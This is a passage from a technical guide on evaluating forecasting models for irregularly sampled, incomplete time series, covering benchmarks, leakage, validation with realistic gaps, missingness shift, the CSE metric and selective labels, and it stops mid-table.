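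Extrapolating a trend is also risky when it rests on few readings. If the history contains only the readings from 8:50 and 9:00, the slope is 60 beats per minute per hour, and a straight line reaches an impossible 360 beats per minute at 13:00. *CTLite*, a small forecaster by Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026), limits such errors by multiplying the slope by (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), where ν is the effective number of readings. Two equally weighted readings therefore reduce the slope to 20. The model also replaces the elapsed time e with (1 − exp(−d·e))/d, which levels off as e grows. With d = 1 per hour, four hours count as 0.98 hours, and the extrapolated heart rate is about 140. The model's learned weights then adjust this value.

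CTLite starts training with the forecast that the last value will continue, and learns corrections to it. It has between 88 and 2,537 trainable parameters, depending on the dataset, but Ma and colleagues report that it had the lowest or second-lowest average error on each of the four datasets they tested.

### A constant forecast as a benchmark

A simple comparison raised doubts about much of the earlier evidence for differential-equation models. In *Physiome-ODE*, Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GraFITi that was given the history but not the time of the requested forecast, so the model had to predict the same value for a variable at every future time. The table shows mean squared errors on three standard sets of intensive-care records.

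| Dataset | Best differential-equation model | Constant forecast | Full GraFITi |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet-2012 | 0.411 | 0.407 | 0.401 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.531 | 0.543 | 0.491 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.336 | 0.324 | 0.285 |

The constant forecast beat all the differential-equation models on two datasets, and on MIMIC-III it was worse only by an amount within the variation between runs. Even the full GraFITi was only slightly better than the constant forecast on PhysioNet-2012. One possible reason is that the records lack important causes of change. For example, blood glucose is hard to forecast without knowing what the patient eats.

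Klötergens and colleagues then generated 50 datasets from differential equations published by biologists. A differential-equation model was the most accurate overall, though no model was best on every dataset. The result shows that such models can work when their assumption is true and the data include all the relevant variables. It is weaker evidence about hospital records, where neither condition is guaranteed. Any comparison should include a constant forecast, since a complicated model that cannot beat it has learned little about how the series changes.

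### The BITS benchmark

BITS, the 2026 benchmark by Yan and colleagues, compares many more designs on eleven datasets from nine domains: healthcare, human activity, climate, cybersecurity, environment, engineering, finance, social events and nature. It describes each dataset by its missing rate, sampling irregularity, skewness and missing pattern complexity. *Skewness* measures how lopsided the values are, averaged over the variables, and is positive when there is a long tail of high values. It ranges from about −0.06 for road vibrations to 3.14 for world events.

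*Missing pattern complexity* measures how varied the masks are. If mask k occurs at a share p_k of the T time steps and there are D variables, it equals

−Σ p_k log p_k / min(log T, D log 2).

The result is 0 if every time step has the same mask and 1 if the masks are as varied as possible. For a long series in which rainfall and gauge readings are each missing 10% of the time, it is 0.47 if they are missing independently and 0.23 if they are always missing together.

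Yan and colleagues found that earlier studies were hard to compare. Many assigned whole series to the training and test sets at random, so training data could come from later dates than test data. Studies also normalised their data differently, which changes the mean squared error. For example, doubling the scale of the values multiplies the error by four. Some studies used unusual forecasting windows, such as 3 hours of history to forecast the next 45 hours.

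BITS uses the same data division and normalisation for every model. It divides eight datasets by time, with the earliest part for training, and assigns whole series at random in the other three, which have too few readings per series. The models include sixteen designs for irregular series, in six classes:

- imputation (mTAN);
- segmentation and aggregation, mostly with patches (tPatchGNN, Hi-Patch, APN, TFMixer, KAFNet, TiWeaver);
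- analysis at several time scales (Warpformer);
- differential equations (Neural Flows, GNeuralFlow, CRU);
- conversion to sets or graphs (SeFT, GraFITi, HyperIMTS, ASTGI);
- direct use of masks and time gaps (GRU-D).

There are also seven models for regular series and three time-series foundation models. The next table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 100 and averaged over three forecast lengths. Only errors in the same row are comparable.

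| Data | Missing rate | Sampling irregularity | Best irregular-series model | GRU-D | Best regular-series model | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.856 | 0.640 | tPatchGNN 0.468 | 0.957 | Crossformer 1.006 | 8.740 |
| US climate | 0.780 | 0.999 | TFMixer 50.48 | 68.96 | DUET 49.01 | 73.85 |
| Human activity | 0.750 | 0.396 | TFMixer 0.363 | 0.561 | DUET 0.390 | 9.425 |
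| Air quality | 0.708 | 0.057 | ASTGI 0.778 | 2.050 | SRSNet 0.672 | 6.915 |
| Exercise sensors | 0.229 | 0.005 | TFMixer 0.599 | 1.775 | SRSNet 0.553 | 5.711 |
| Computing cluster | 0.057 | 4.111 | ASTGI 4.177 | 4.504 | SRSNet 4.269 | 4.337 |
| World events | 0.042 | 1.279 | ASTGI 1.826 | 1.837 | Crossformer 1.894 | 3.884 |
| Stock prices | 0.001 | 0.606 | TiWeaver 0.300 | 1.175 | DUET 0.539 | 0.439 |
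| Seabird tracks | 0.001 | 0.283 | ASTGI 0.022 | 0.164 | SRSNet 0.019 | 0.038 |
| Road vibrations | 0.001 | 0.000 | Several 0.381 | 0.381 | Several 0.375 | 0.379 |
| Network traffic | 0.000 | 0.637 | TiWeaver 2.156 | 2.424 | DUET 2.276 | 2.231 |

No design was best on every dataset. TiWeaver and ASTGI had the best average ranks for squared error. tPatchGNN was the best model on the intensive-care data but did poorly on the climate and air-quality data. GRU-D almost matched the best model on the world-events data but had about twice tPatchGNN's error on the intensive-care data. None of the three differential-equation models was the sole winner on any dataset.

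Models designed for irregular series usually did better than models designed for regular ones, but a regular-series model had the lowest error on five of the eleven datasets. Two of those five, climate and air quality, have more than 70% of their values missing. Designing a model for irregular timing therefore does not guarantee a better forecast, and builders should also test a regular-series model.

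Small differences in the table are weak evidence. Six of the datasets contain eleven series or fewer, and exercise sensors contribute only two. The scores are reported without margins of error, and they give more weight to periods with many readings.

The ranking also depends on the metric. Besides squared error, Yan and colleagues used *dynamic time warping* (DTW), which stretches the time axis to align two series before measuring the distance between them. TFMixer ranked first by DTW. In one climate example, Warpformer had a lower squared error than Neural Flows, but Neural Flows followed the rises and falls better and had a lower DTW distance.

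In an invented example, a river rises by 0, 10, 0 and 0 on four days. A flat forecast of 2.5 has a mean squared error of 18.75. A forecast of 0, 0, 10 and 0 predicts the right peak one day late and has an error of 50. Dynamic time warping (DTW) reverses the ranking, with a distance of 15 for the flat forecast and 0 for the late peak. The late peak may be useful for planning a reservoir but not for an evacuation, so the builder should choose the metric according to how people will use the forecast.

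### Time-series foundation models

The three foundation models in BITS are MIRA, Sundial and Timer. Yan and colleagues tested them *zero-shot*, meaning without training on the benchmark's data. MIRA performed best on every dataset except road vibrations, where Sundial did. MIRA's developers had designed it for medical data, but its error on intensive care data was about 19 times that of tPatchGNN.

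MIRA came close to the specialised models on network traffic and the computing cluster, and it beat all the regular-series models on stock prices. The computing cluster has the most irregular timing of all eleven datasets but few missing values. Yan and colleagues suggest that missing values may be a greater obstacle for these models than uneven timing. However, MIRA had twice the best model's error on world events, even though only 4% of the values in that dataset are missing.

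The comparison is between foundation models used without further training and models trained on each dataset, so it does not show how well the foundation models would do after further training. It also does not contradict the earlier success of TabPFN-TS, which was in filling in missing values rather than forecasting.

### When the measurement schedule changes

Training and test data split from one dataset usually have the same sampling pattern. In *Domain Generalization under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that pattern changes. Their benchmark, HAR-C, uses smartphone recordings of six human activities and keeps 20% of the readings. They trained a simple network on readings taken at random times, with the same times for all sensor channels, and then changed the schedule but not the number of readings.

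| Schedule in the test | Ordinary training | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Random times, as in training | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Evenly spaced times | 81.0% | 86.5% |
| Different times for each channel | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| Fixed uneven split between channels | 54.1% | 74.9% |
| Mostly at the start | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| Mostly at the end | 61.1% | 79.2% |

SeFT, mTAN and GRU-D also lost accuracy, so even networks designed for irregular series are vulnerable. PRISM, a training method by Kim and colleagues, recovered much of the lost accuracy with the same number of readings. Part of the loss could still be unavoidable, since readings bunched at the start of a series provide little information about its end.

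For each training case, PRISM creates four versions with random times and channels hidden, and updates the network on the version with the largest loss. It also uses two pre-trained encoders, one for the values and one for the schedule. Adding the encoders raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%. Training on versions with hidden data then raised it to 79.6%, just over half of the total gain, and choosing the version with the largest loss raised it to 80.6%. A builder can therefore get much of the benefit by hiding whole times and channels during ordinary training.

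Kim and colleagues also tested whether networks use the schedule as a shortcut. They linked each activity to its own schedule in the training data. The stronger the link, the more often the network predicted the activity associated with the schedule, even when the sensor values showed a different activity. Hospital records offer a similar shortcut. In data from many American hospitals, a model given only the masks predicted deaths much better than chance, but it was markedly less accurate in another region.

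PRISM raised the average AUC for predicting deaths in unseen regions from 0.797 to 0.825. In the shortcut test, it was more accurate than ordinary training when the schedule and the sensor values conflicted, but its predictions matched the misleading schedule about as often.

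## Building a test set with the gaps the model will meet in use

A network can score well in testing and then fail in use because the test cases had fewer gaps than the new ones, or gaps of a different kind. The river builder, who deleted every hour without a gauge reading, is about to make this mistake. A fair test takes five steps:

1. Split the data by time, site or region, depending on the claim the test has to support.
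2. Fit the imputer and the scaling on the training set alone.
3. Put the gaps expected at deployment into the validation and test sets.
4. Report the error separately for each mask.
5. Try the model on gaps it has not met.

### Splitting by time, site or region

| Claim about the model | Cases to hold out for the test |
|---|---|
| It will work next year on the same river | The latest period |
| It will work for new patients at the same hospital | All records of some patients |
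| It will work at another hospital | All records of some hospitals |
| It will work in a region that supplied no training data | All sites in some regions |

A random split of single hours supports none of these claims. If 80% of the hours go into the training set at random, 96% of the test hours have at least one neighbouring hour there (1 − 0.2²). In the earlier example, gauge readings one hour apart had a correlation of 0.95. A flexible network can therefore do well on the test by memorising floods from neighbouring hours, which won't help it predict next year's. Holding out the last year removes the problem except at the boundary, where dropping three days reduces the correlation to about 0.02. BITS divides most of its datasets by time for a similar reason.

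A split by time has another advantage, which is that the latest period usually has gaps most like those the model will meet.

A test at one site can be badly misleading about how a model will perform at others. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, trained linear models to predict deaths at two hospitals with 3,006 and 2,663 patients. The model from the first hospital had an AUC of 0.713 on new patients there but only 0.576 at the second. The model from the second hospital had an AUC of 0.601 there and 0.593 at the first. Testing only at the first hospital would have greatly overstated how well its model worked elsewhere, while testing only at the second would have given about the right estimate. The margins of error are wide, and the two hospitals probably differ in their patients as well as their record-keeping, so gaps in the data probably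 don't explain the whole drop.

Two hospitals are also too few to show much about how hospitals vary. With records from ten, the builder can hold out each hospital in turn and report all ten scores.

### Keeping test data out of the imputer and the scaling

*Leakage* means that the model or its inputs contain information that would not be available at the moment of prediction. It is easy to overlook in imputation. Le Morvan and Varoquaux point out that two earlier benchmarks fitted their imputers on the training and test sets together. In their own experiments, they fitted one imputer on the training set and used it for the training, validation and test sets. They also computed the means and variances used to standardise the inputs from the training set only.

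How much leakage changes the score depends on the imputer. A mean taken over thousands of hours hardly changes when the test hours are included, but leakage can change the score much more when the imputer uses neighbouring readings. For example, a forecaster might compute X1 + 2·X2 with a filled gauge reading for an hour that is twelve hours after the last reading and twelve hours before the next. If the test program interpolates between the two readings, the forecast has an error variance of 3.26. The live forecaster can only carry the last reading forward, and its error variance is 4.68.

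The outcome can leak too. Suppose someone completed the archive by estimating each missing gauge reading from the rainfall and the level at the town. The best estimate is

0.6·X1 + 0.36·(Y − 2.2·X1),

so the forecast X1 + 2·X2 becomes 2.2·X1 + 0.72·(Y − 2.2·X1). It already contains 72% of the difference it is supposed to predict. The error variance is 0.28² × 3.56 = 0.28, although no honest forecaster can get below 1 even with complete inputs. In real data nobody knows the lower limit, so a score like this might pass for a very good model.

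Fitting a separate imputer on the test set avoids sharing data but causes a different error, which can distort the score in either direction. Le Morvan and Varoquaux call this error *imputation shift* and found it in a third benchmark.

- **Too good.** A forecaster trained on complete hours fills missing gauge readings with the training mean, 0. The test year is wetter, and the gauge averages 1. An imputer fitted on the test year fills in 1, which gives a mean squared error of 5 in the outage hours. The live forecaster still fills in 0, and its error in such a year is 5 + 2² = 9.
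- **Too bad.** A flexible network that has learned to read an exact 0 as "missing" receives 0.1 from an imputer fitted on the test set. It forecasts X1 + 0.2 where it should forecast 2.2·X1, so its error is 5.04 instead of 3.56.

In both cases, the remedy is to save the fitted imputer and scaling with the network's weights and test them as one unit.

### Reproducing the gaps expected at deployment

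Real gaps are the best test material, so the builder of the river model should start by restoring the deleted outage hours. If there are too few of these, the builder can copy the missing-value masks from a log of the live equipment and apply them to complete hours. Each outage should be kept whole, and inputs that fail together should be masked together.

Masks copied in this way no longer depend on the values they hide. If outages mostly happen in storms, the builder should at least copy each mask onto hours with similar rainfall. If the gauge fails because its own reading is high, the builder needs recorded high readings to hide, perhaps from a temporary second gauge.

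Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, measured what it costs to validate with the wrong kind of gap. They took 64 datasets in which the task is to assign a series to a class, and trained three classifiers on complete series:

- a nearest-neighbour method that compares series by dynamic time warping;
- MiniRocket, which passes a series through 10,000 filters and fits a linear classifier to the results;
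- a random forest that uses ten summary statistics, such as the mean and the slope.

They then hid 5% to 30% of the readings in the validation and test sets, either at scattered single points or in one continuous block, and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. For each dataset, they chose the classifier with the best validation score and scored it on the test set. The score was *balanced accuracy*, the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes.

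| Gaps in validation | Gaps in test | Balanced accuracy of the chosen classifier | Points below the best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single points | Single points | 79.4% | 2.06 |
| Block | Single points | 77.6% | 3.89 |
| Block | Block | 67.9% | 2.49 |
| Single points | Block | 67.4% | 2.93 |

Validating with the wrong kind of gap lowered the score by 1.14 points on average (95% interval 0.79 to 1.51), and the score fell on 49 of the 64 datasets. There was no measurable drop with 5% of the data missing, but the drop was 2.46 points with 30% missing.

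Most of the performance loss arose when the test gaps were single points (1.84 points, against 0.44 for blocks, which could be chance). Zhao and colleagues suggest an explanation, though their study was not designed to test it. MiniRocket was usually the best classifier on series with scattered gaps, but validating with blocks meant it was chosen less often. The classifiers chosen instead scored 10 to 15 points below the best. On series with blocks, MiniRocket was still close to the best, so choosing it for the wrong reason did little harm. The imbalance therefore probably comes from this set of candidates and not from a general difference between points and blocks. In the main experiment, a block could run off the end of a series and continue at its beginning. When the researchers ruled this out, the average loss rose to 1.67 points, and the loss in block tests rose to 1.10 and could no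 longer be explained by chance.

The classifiers chosen with scattered gaps, shown in the table's first and last rows, scored 79.4% on scattered gaps but 67.4% on long outages, with the same number of readings missing. This 12-point difference is larger than the effect the study set out to measure. A builder who tests with scattered gaps and deploys with long outages will often pick a reasonable model, but will overestimate its accuracy by far more than the 1 or 2 points lost by choosing poorly.

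These figures may not apply to neural networks trained on incomplete data. None of the three classifiers learns by back-propagation, all three were trained on complete series, and the values were missing completely at random.

### Handling gaps in the test as in use

How the tester handles a gap matters as much as the gap itself. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) studied this for clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk from a few measurements. They define *validation bias* as the difference between a model's performance at deployment, with gaps handled as planned, and its performance in validation, where gaps may be handled differently. The bias is zero by definition if both use the same method.

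The river example shows how large it can be. In use, the forecaster fills a missing gauge reading with 0.6·X1 and computes X1 + 2·X2, so its error variance in outage hours is 3.56. Five testers might report the following figures for those hours.

| What the tester does about a missing gauge reading | Reported error variance | Validation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fills it with 0.6·X1, as in use | 3.56 | 0 |
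| Leaves the hour out and reports the complete hours | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| Fills it with the mean, 0 | 5.00 | −1.44 |
| Draws it at random, given the rainfall | 6.12 | −2.56 |
| Draws it at random, given the rainfall and the level at the town | 1.00 | 2.56 |

A positive bias means the model will do worse in use than the test suggested. The random draws in the last two rows are multiple imputation. The tester scores each filled copy separately, then averages the scores.

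The method in the last row estimates how the forecaster would score if the gauge had never failed. It looks like leakage because its draws take the outcome into account, but this restores the relationships that complete data would have had. Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend it for models that will only ever receive complete cases. In their simulations, it gave unbiased estimates for such models as long as the gaps did not depend on the missing value itself. When they did, no method of filling the validation data worked.

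The simulations covered 600 scenarios with two predictors, one of them incomplete, and 100,000 cases each for development and validation. For models whose inputs will have gaps in use, the only consistently reliable method was to handle gaps in validation the same way as in deployment. The bias depended mainly on how the tester handled gaps, and much less on how the developers had handled them when they built the model. Someone who tests another team's model should therefore handle gaps as they will be handled in use, even if the developers did something else. According to Tsvetanova and colleagues, published studies often use multiple imputation to validate a model that will fill gaps with means in use, a combination that gave biased estimates in the simulations.

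The same researchers also used records of 6,600 lung-surgery patients, of whom 204 died within 90 days. The choice of method was less delicate here, since regression imputation and multiple imputation could replace each other in validation with little harm, but mean imputation and dropping incomplete cases gave quite different scores from either. The registry had removed every variable with more than 20% missing, which may have made the methods look more alike than they are. The study used only logistic regression, but the river figures suggest that the problem doesn't depend on the type of model.

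An estimate can be wrong even when the validation bias is zero, because the definition of validation bias assumes that the validation cases come from the population in which the model will be used, with the same pattern of gaps. For example, a score measured with the right imputer on a year with 5% outages is still wrong for a year with 50% outages.

### Reporting the error for each mask

An overall score depends on the proportion of easy and hard cases in the test set. If the builder reports the error for each mask, anyone can recalculate the overall error for a different mix of masks without a new test. For example, if a perfect river forecaster has an error of 1 when the gauge works and 3.56 when it is out, its expected error at a site with outages 10% of the time is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3.56 ≈ 1.26. This calculation is valid only if the outages at the new site have the same kind of cause as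 those in the test set.

An average can also hide poor performance on one group, and not always the group one would expect. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) reports prediction intervals that contained the true outcome for 90% of patients overall but for only 82% of a group with few missing values.

Each figure needs the number of cases beside it. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, a mean squared error estimated from n cases has a relative standard error of about √(2/n). For the 88 hours a year in which only the rainfall is missing, the relative standard error is about 15%, so an estimate of 1.64 could easily be off by 0.25. Hours within the same outage are not independent, because they share the same weather, so the report should give the number of separate outages as well as the number of hours.

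Reporting by mask also lets the builder check simulated gaps against real ones. The builder hides the gauge reading in the complete test hours and compares the resulting error with the error in real outages. If the gauge fails at random, the forecast 2.2·X1 has an error of about 3.56 in both. If the gauge fails whenever its reading would exceed 2, the error is about 3.4 in the hours with hidden readings and about 11.3 in the real outages. A difference like this shows that hidden readings are a poor substitute for real outages in this test. It doesn't prove that the gaps are MNAR, since outages might happen in weather that is harder to forecast.

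### When the gaps change after the test

Even a test set that matches the gaps in use reflects only one period. Catoire and colleagues point out that a measurement emergency staff often skip may later become routine. Zhou and colleagues ask when a model trained before a missingness shift, a change in the pattern of missing data, remains the best one afterward, assuming that the joint distribution of the complete inputs and outcomes stays the same.

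The answer depends largely on whether the model receives the mask. *Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs that leaves the distribution of the outcome for any given input unchanged. Zhou and colleagues proved that missingness shift is a case of covariate shift if the mask is one of the inputs and the gaps are completely random or depend only on inputs that are always recorded. In the river example, the best forecast is 2.2·X1 without the gauge and X1 + 2·X2 with it. More outages make the harder case, forecasting without the gauge, more frequent, but they don't change either formula because neither contains the outage rate.

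This is no longer true if the record contains a 0 in place of each gap and no flag. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in the records of a regional healthcare provider, which marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19 when the true share in the region was at least 75.7%. Many people had been vaccinated elsewhere, so an entry of "not vaccinated" could mean that the person was unvaccinated or that nobody had told the provider about the vaccination.

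A hypothetical example shows how adding a vaccination question to the hospital's intake form can change the risk associated with a missing record. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are vaccinated, but the old records show only 400 of them. Severe illness follows in 2% of vaccinated patients and 10% of the others. Of the 600 patients with no vaccination on record, 400 are vaccinated, so the group's risk is 28 in 600, or 4.7%. With the new form, the records show 760 of the 800 vaccinated patients. The group without a record shrinks to 240, of whom only 40 are vaccinated, and its risk rises to 20.8 in 240, or 8.7%. No patient's health has changed, but a model trained on the old records would now underestimate the risk for patients without a record by almost half.

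For the river, suppose rainfall is always available and random gauge outages rise from 20% to 60% of hours. One forecaster receives the mask and has learned the best formula for each case. Another is a linear model that does not receive the mask and was trained and validated on records with a 0 in each gap.

| Forecaster | Error at 20% outages | Error at 60% outages | Error at 60% after refitting |
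|---|---|---|---|
| Best forecast, gaps flagged | 1.51 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| Linear model, gaps recorded as 0 | 1.72 | 3.01 | 2.79 |

The first forecaster gets worse only because it has less information, so refitting it would gain nothing. The linear model must use the same rainfall weight whether or not the gauge is working. The best compromise is 1.34 for the rainfall and 1.80 for the gauge at 20% outages, and 1.84 and 1.50 at 60%. When outages rise to 60%, keeping the old weights adds 0.22 to the model's error. Even with the new weights, its error is 0.25 higher than the best forecast's.

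A linear model that received the mask would have exactly the same errors, as in the earlier example with 50% outages, so the missing flag does not explain all of them. Under covariate shift, the best predictor stays the same, but a model too simple to represent it may still need refitting. A flexible network could manage without the flag here, since a real gauge reading is almost never exactly 0. It would need the flag for the vaccination records, or for a rain gauge that records 0 both in dry hours and when its logger is down.

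The builder could have predicted this error from a report that listed errors separately for each mask. The linear model trained at 20% has an error of 1.07 in complete hours and 4.30 in outages, so when outages make up 60% of hours, its overall error is 0.4 × 1.07 + 0.6 × 4.30 = 3.01.

Without flags, the data don't reveal how many values are missing. As Zhou and colleagues note, a yes-or-no input that is truly "yes" half the time, with half the yeses lost, looks just like one that is "yes" a quarter of the time with none lost. But the *change* in the missing rate can still be estimated by comparing how often non-zero values occur:

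(1 − new missing rate) / (1 − old missing rate) = new share of non-zero values / old share of non-zero values.

For the river, this ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The builder can therefore set half of the recorded gauge readings in the old training data to 0 and refit, which gives the figure of 2.79 without any outcomes from the new period. Zhou and colleagues tried this with a small neural network on three datasets with real inputs and artificial outcomes, where the new data had more gaps than the old. On the bank data, the error fell from 0.322 to 0.294 of the outcome's variance, as low as the error from training on labelled new data (0.295). The other two datasets showed the same pattern.

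The method assumes that each value goes missing independently and at random, and that nothing else has changed. Between the two real hospitals, where these assumptions probably fail, the adjustment lowered the AUC from 0.593 to 0.555 in one direction and from 0.576 to 0.511 in the other. The method also cannot restore values when the new data have fewer gaps than the old, although Zhou and colleagues derive a formula that covers this case for linear models.

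### Trying the model on gaps it has not met

When gaps depend on the unseen values, a change in the gaps can mislead a model that has learned the conditional target, even if the change is flagged. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, found that a model can in theory be robust to shifts in which the gaps depend only on recorded values, but the methods they tried did not achieve this reliably in practice. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* proposes a training method for when nobody knows how the masks will change. The method builds on the observation that each mask has its own best predictor, which stays the same. It discourages the network from relying on associations between the mask and the inputs.

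Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, tested such a change on graph neural networks. These predict something about each item in a linked set, such as connected sensors, from its own inputs and its neighbours'. In training, half of the input values were missing, and high values went missing more often. The researchers then tested the networks on the same kind of gap, and on data with 0%, 25% and 50% of values missing completely at random.

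In most cases the networks were less accurate with 25% of values missing at random than with 50% missing in the pattern they were trained on, because a gap no longer meant the same thing. The river forecaster trained on data from a gauge that fails above 2 has the same weakness. At a rainfall of 1, it forecasts about 5.6 whenever the gauge is down. If the operator repairs the mounting and the remaining outages are random, the level in those hours averages 2.2. The forecaster's mean squared error is then about 15, against 3.56 for the best forecast.

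In tests by Ferrini and colleagues, a standard graph network with zeros in the gaps and the mask as extra inputs was usually among the most accurate models both before and after the pattern of gaps changed. They included the change partly because networks that receive the mask could lose the most accuracy from it. The evidence comes from four fairly small datasets and one direction of change, from value-dependent gaps to random ones or none, so it doesn't show that using the mask is safe in general.

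The same study found that some popular stress tests are too easy. In three standard benchmarks, each input records whether a certain word occurs in a document, or something similar, and 90% to 99% of the entries are 0, so deleting values at random removes little information. All the networks kept high scores until about 85% to 90% of the entries were gone, but on dense physical or medical measurements most of them declined much earlier. A stress test should hide inputs that the model needs.

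With 20 inputs there are over a million masks, so nobody can test them all. A short list based on the inventory will usually find the worst problems:

- each input missing alone, for the whole test period;
- all the inputs that share a power supply, a data link or a supplier missing together;
- outages several times longer than any in the training data;
- no gaps at all, if the training data had many;
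- gaps with a different cause, such as random outages for a model trained on outages during floods.

The program should apply every mask to the same test cases, so that differences in error come from the gaps and not the weather. If it places gaps at random, it should repeat the test with several placements. The results belong in a separate table, because averaging them into the main score would give rare failures more weight than they will have in use. If the builder changes the model because of a stress test, that test has become part of validation, and the final check must use cases that did not influence the change.

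Each result should also be compared with a baseline, and the simplest is a forecast that ignores all the inputs. For the river, this baseline always predicts the average level, with an error variance of 8.4. Suppose the builder never restored the deleted hours, and the untrained weights on the mask happen to add 3 to the forecast whenever the gauge is down. The forecaster still scores a perfect 1.00 on complete test hours, but in an outage it computes X1 + 3, and its mean squared error is 5 + 3² = 14, which is worse than the baseline.

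## Scoring predictions when the true outcomes are only partly recorded

The tests described so far compare each forecast with a known outcome, but some outcomes may not be recorded. An observer may read the river level at the town only a few times a day, and a hospital may confirm a diagnosis only in patients whose doctors ordered the test. A score based on the recorded outcomes measures accuracy only for those moments or patients, which may be easier or harder to predict than the rest.

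### Forecasts checked at irregular times

Suppose two models forecast the level at the town over the next ten hours. Model A has a squared error of 1 in the first four hours and 4 in the last six, and model B has a squared error of 2 throughout. An observer reads the level eight times in the first four hours but, because it gets dark, only twice in the last six. Model A's mean squared error over these readings is (8 × 1 + 2 × 4)/10 = 1.6, which is lower than model B's 2, even though model B is more accurate over the full ten hours, when model A averages (4 × 1 + 6 × 4)/10 = 2.8.

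Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond MSE*, analyse this problem. If a series has n readings with squared errors e_i, the usual score is

mean squared error = (1/n) × Σ e_i.

With many readings, this approaches ∫ e(t)·p(t) dt, where p(t) is the *sampling density*, which is high at times when readings are frequent. Someone who wants every hour to count equally needs (1/T) × ∫ e(t) dt instead, where T is the length of the period. Li and colleagues call this the continuous-time risk. They estimate it with the *Continuous-time Squared Error* (CSE), which divides each error by the estimated density p_i at the time of the reading:

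CSE = Σ (e_i / p_i) / Σ (1 / p_i).

Both scores are then averages over all the test series, with equal weight for each series.

In the example, the density is 0.8/4 = 0.2 per hour in the early period and 0.2/6 = 0.033 per hour in the late period, so each early reading has a weight of 5 and each late reading a weight of 30. Model A's CSE is (8 × 5 × 1 + 2 × 30 × 4)/(8 × 5 + 2 × 30) = 2.8, which is the correct average.

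The two risks can differ for two reasons. Readings may cluster at times when every series is easy to predict, as in the example. Staff may also take more readings at a given time from the series that are hardest to predict, such as those of unstable patients.

Li and colleagues proved that CSE approaches the continuous-time risk as the number of series and the number of readings per series grow without limit. The proof assumes that the errors are bounded, that the reading times in a series are drawn independently from its sampling density, and that the estimate of this density becomes accurate. The most important assumption is that the density stays above some positive minimum at every time. This assumption fails if the observer never reads the level after dark. A's CSE is then 1 and B's is 2, and no weighting can show that A is worse at night.

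### How few readings make the weights unstable

The two late readings in the example carry 60% of the total weight. If the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, A's CSE over a single ten-hour period has a standard deviation of 2.4, compared with 0.9 for its mean squared error. Averaging over 100 such periods would reduce the CSE's standard deviation to 0.24.

In practice, the program also has to estimate the density. Li and colleagues use a kernel estimate, which is high when a series has other readings close by. Suppose the observer reads the level every half hour from 0:15 to 3:45, then at 5:30 and 8:30. The last reading is three hours from its nearest neighbour, so it receives about 96% of the weight, and A's CSE is about 3.9 instead of 2.8. The ranking is correct, but the score depends almost entirely on one reading. A builder who uses CSE should therefore report the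 largest share of the weight that any reading carries. Li and colleagues' code does not cap the weights. Capping them makes the score more stable but brings back some of the bias.

The best evidence for CSE comes from four datasets in which the researchers knew the full curve. In one test, they placed 90% of the readings near the start of the forecast period. On artificial series that become harder to predict later, the mean squared error was wrong by 80.6% and CSE by 34.7%. Ranking five models by CSE gave the correct order on all four datasets, while ranking them by mean squared error gave at least one mistake on each. On weather data, the model with the lowest mean squared error was actually the third best.

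These tests had 128 readings per series, far more than many real records have. On eight real datasets with eleven models, switching from mean squared error to CSE reversed the order of 11 of the 440 pairs of models. The best model changed on two datasets, but the margins were small. On intensive-care data, GraFITi beat HyperIMTS on mean squared error (0.589 against 0.594, where lower is better) but did worse on CSE (0.602 against 0.592). GraFITi's scores had a standard deviation of almost 0.03 between training runs, so neither difference is strong evidence that one model is better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from real data which score is right, because the full curves are unknown.

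The BITS rankings changed with the metric, and the right metric depends on how people will use the forecast. Weighting every hour equally suits a flood warning that runs day and night. If doctors look at a forecast only on their morning rounds, the errors at that time matter most.

### Outcomes that are never recorded for some cases

*Selective labels* are outcomes recorded only for cases that an earlier decision selected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives bail and lending as examples. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it grants bail, and a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan.

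Suppose a model predicts whether each of 1,000 patients has a certain disease, and doctors order the confirming test for 700 of them. The model is right for 630 of the 700, or 90%. Its accuracy over all 1,000 patients could be as low as 630/1,000 = 63%, if it is wrong for every untested patient, or as high as 930/1,000 = 93%, if it is right for all of them. These are *worst-case bounds*, and they need no assumption about why doctors ordered the test. In general,

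lowest accuracy = share tested × accuracy among the tested,

highest accuracy = lowest accuracy + share untested.

The range is as wide as the share of untested patients, here 30 percentage points. Even with a million patients, it would still be 63% to 93% if testing habits stayed the same.

The difference between two models' scores can be known much more precisely than either score. Suppose a second model is right for 595 of the tested patients, 35 fewer than the first, and the two models disagree about only 20 of the 300 untested patients. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the unknown outcome does not affect the difference between them. Whatever the missing outcomes are, the first model is right for 15 to 55 more patients than the second. Liu and colleagues use a related idea to compare algorithms on accuracy and fairness. They score every algorithm against the same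 possible set of missing outcomes, and can sometimes find an alternative that improves on the current algorithm for every such set.

### Weighting the recorded outcomes

An assumption about which patients doctors test can reduce the range to a single figure. Suppose the 1,000 patients fall into two groups.

| | With symptoms | Without symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 600 | 400 |
| Tested | 560 | 140 |
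| Model right, among the tested | 532 (95%) | 98 (70%) |

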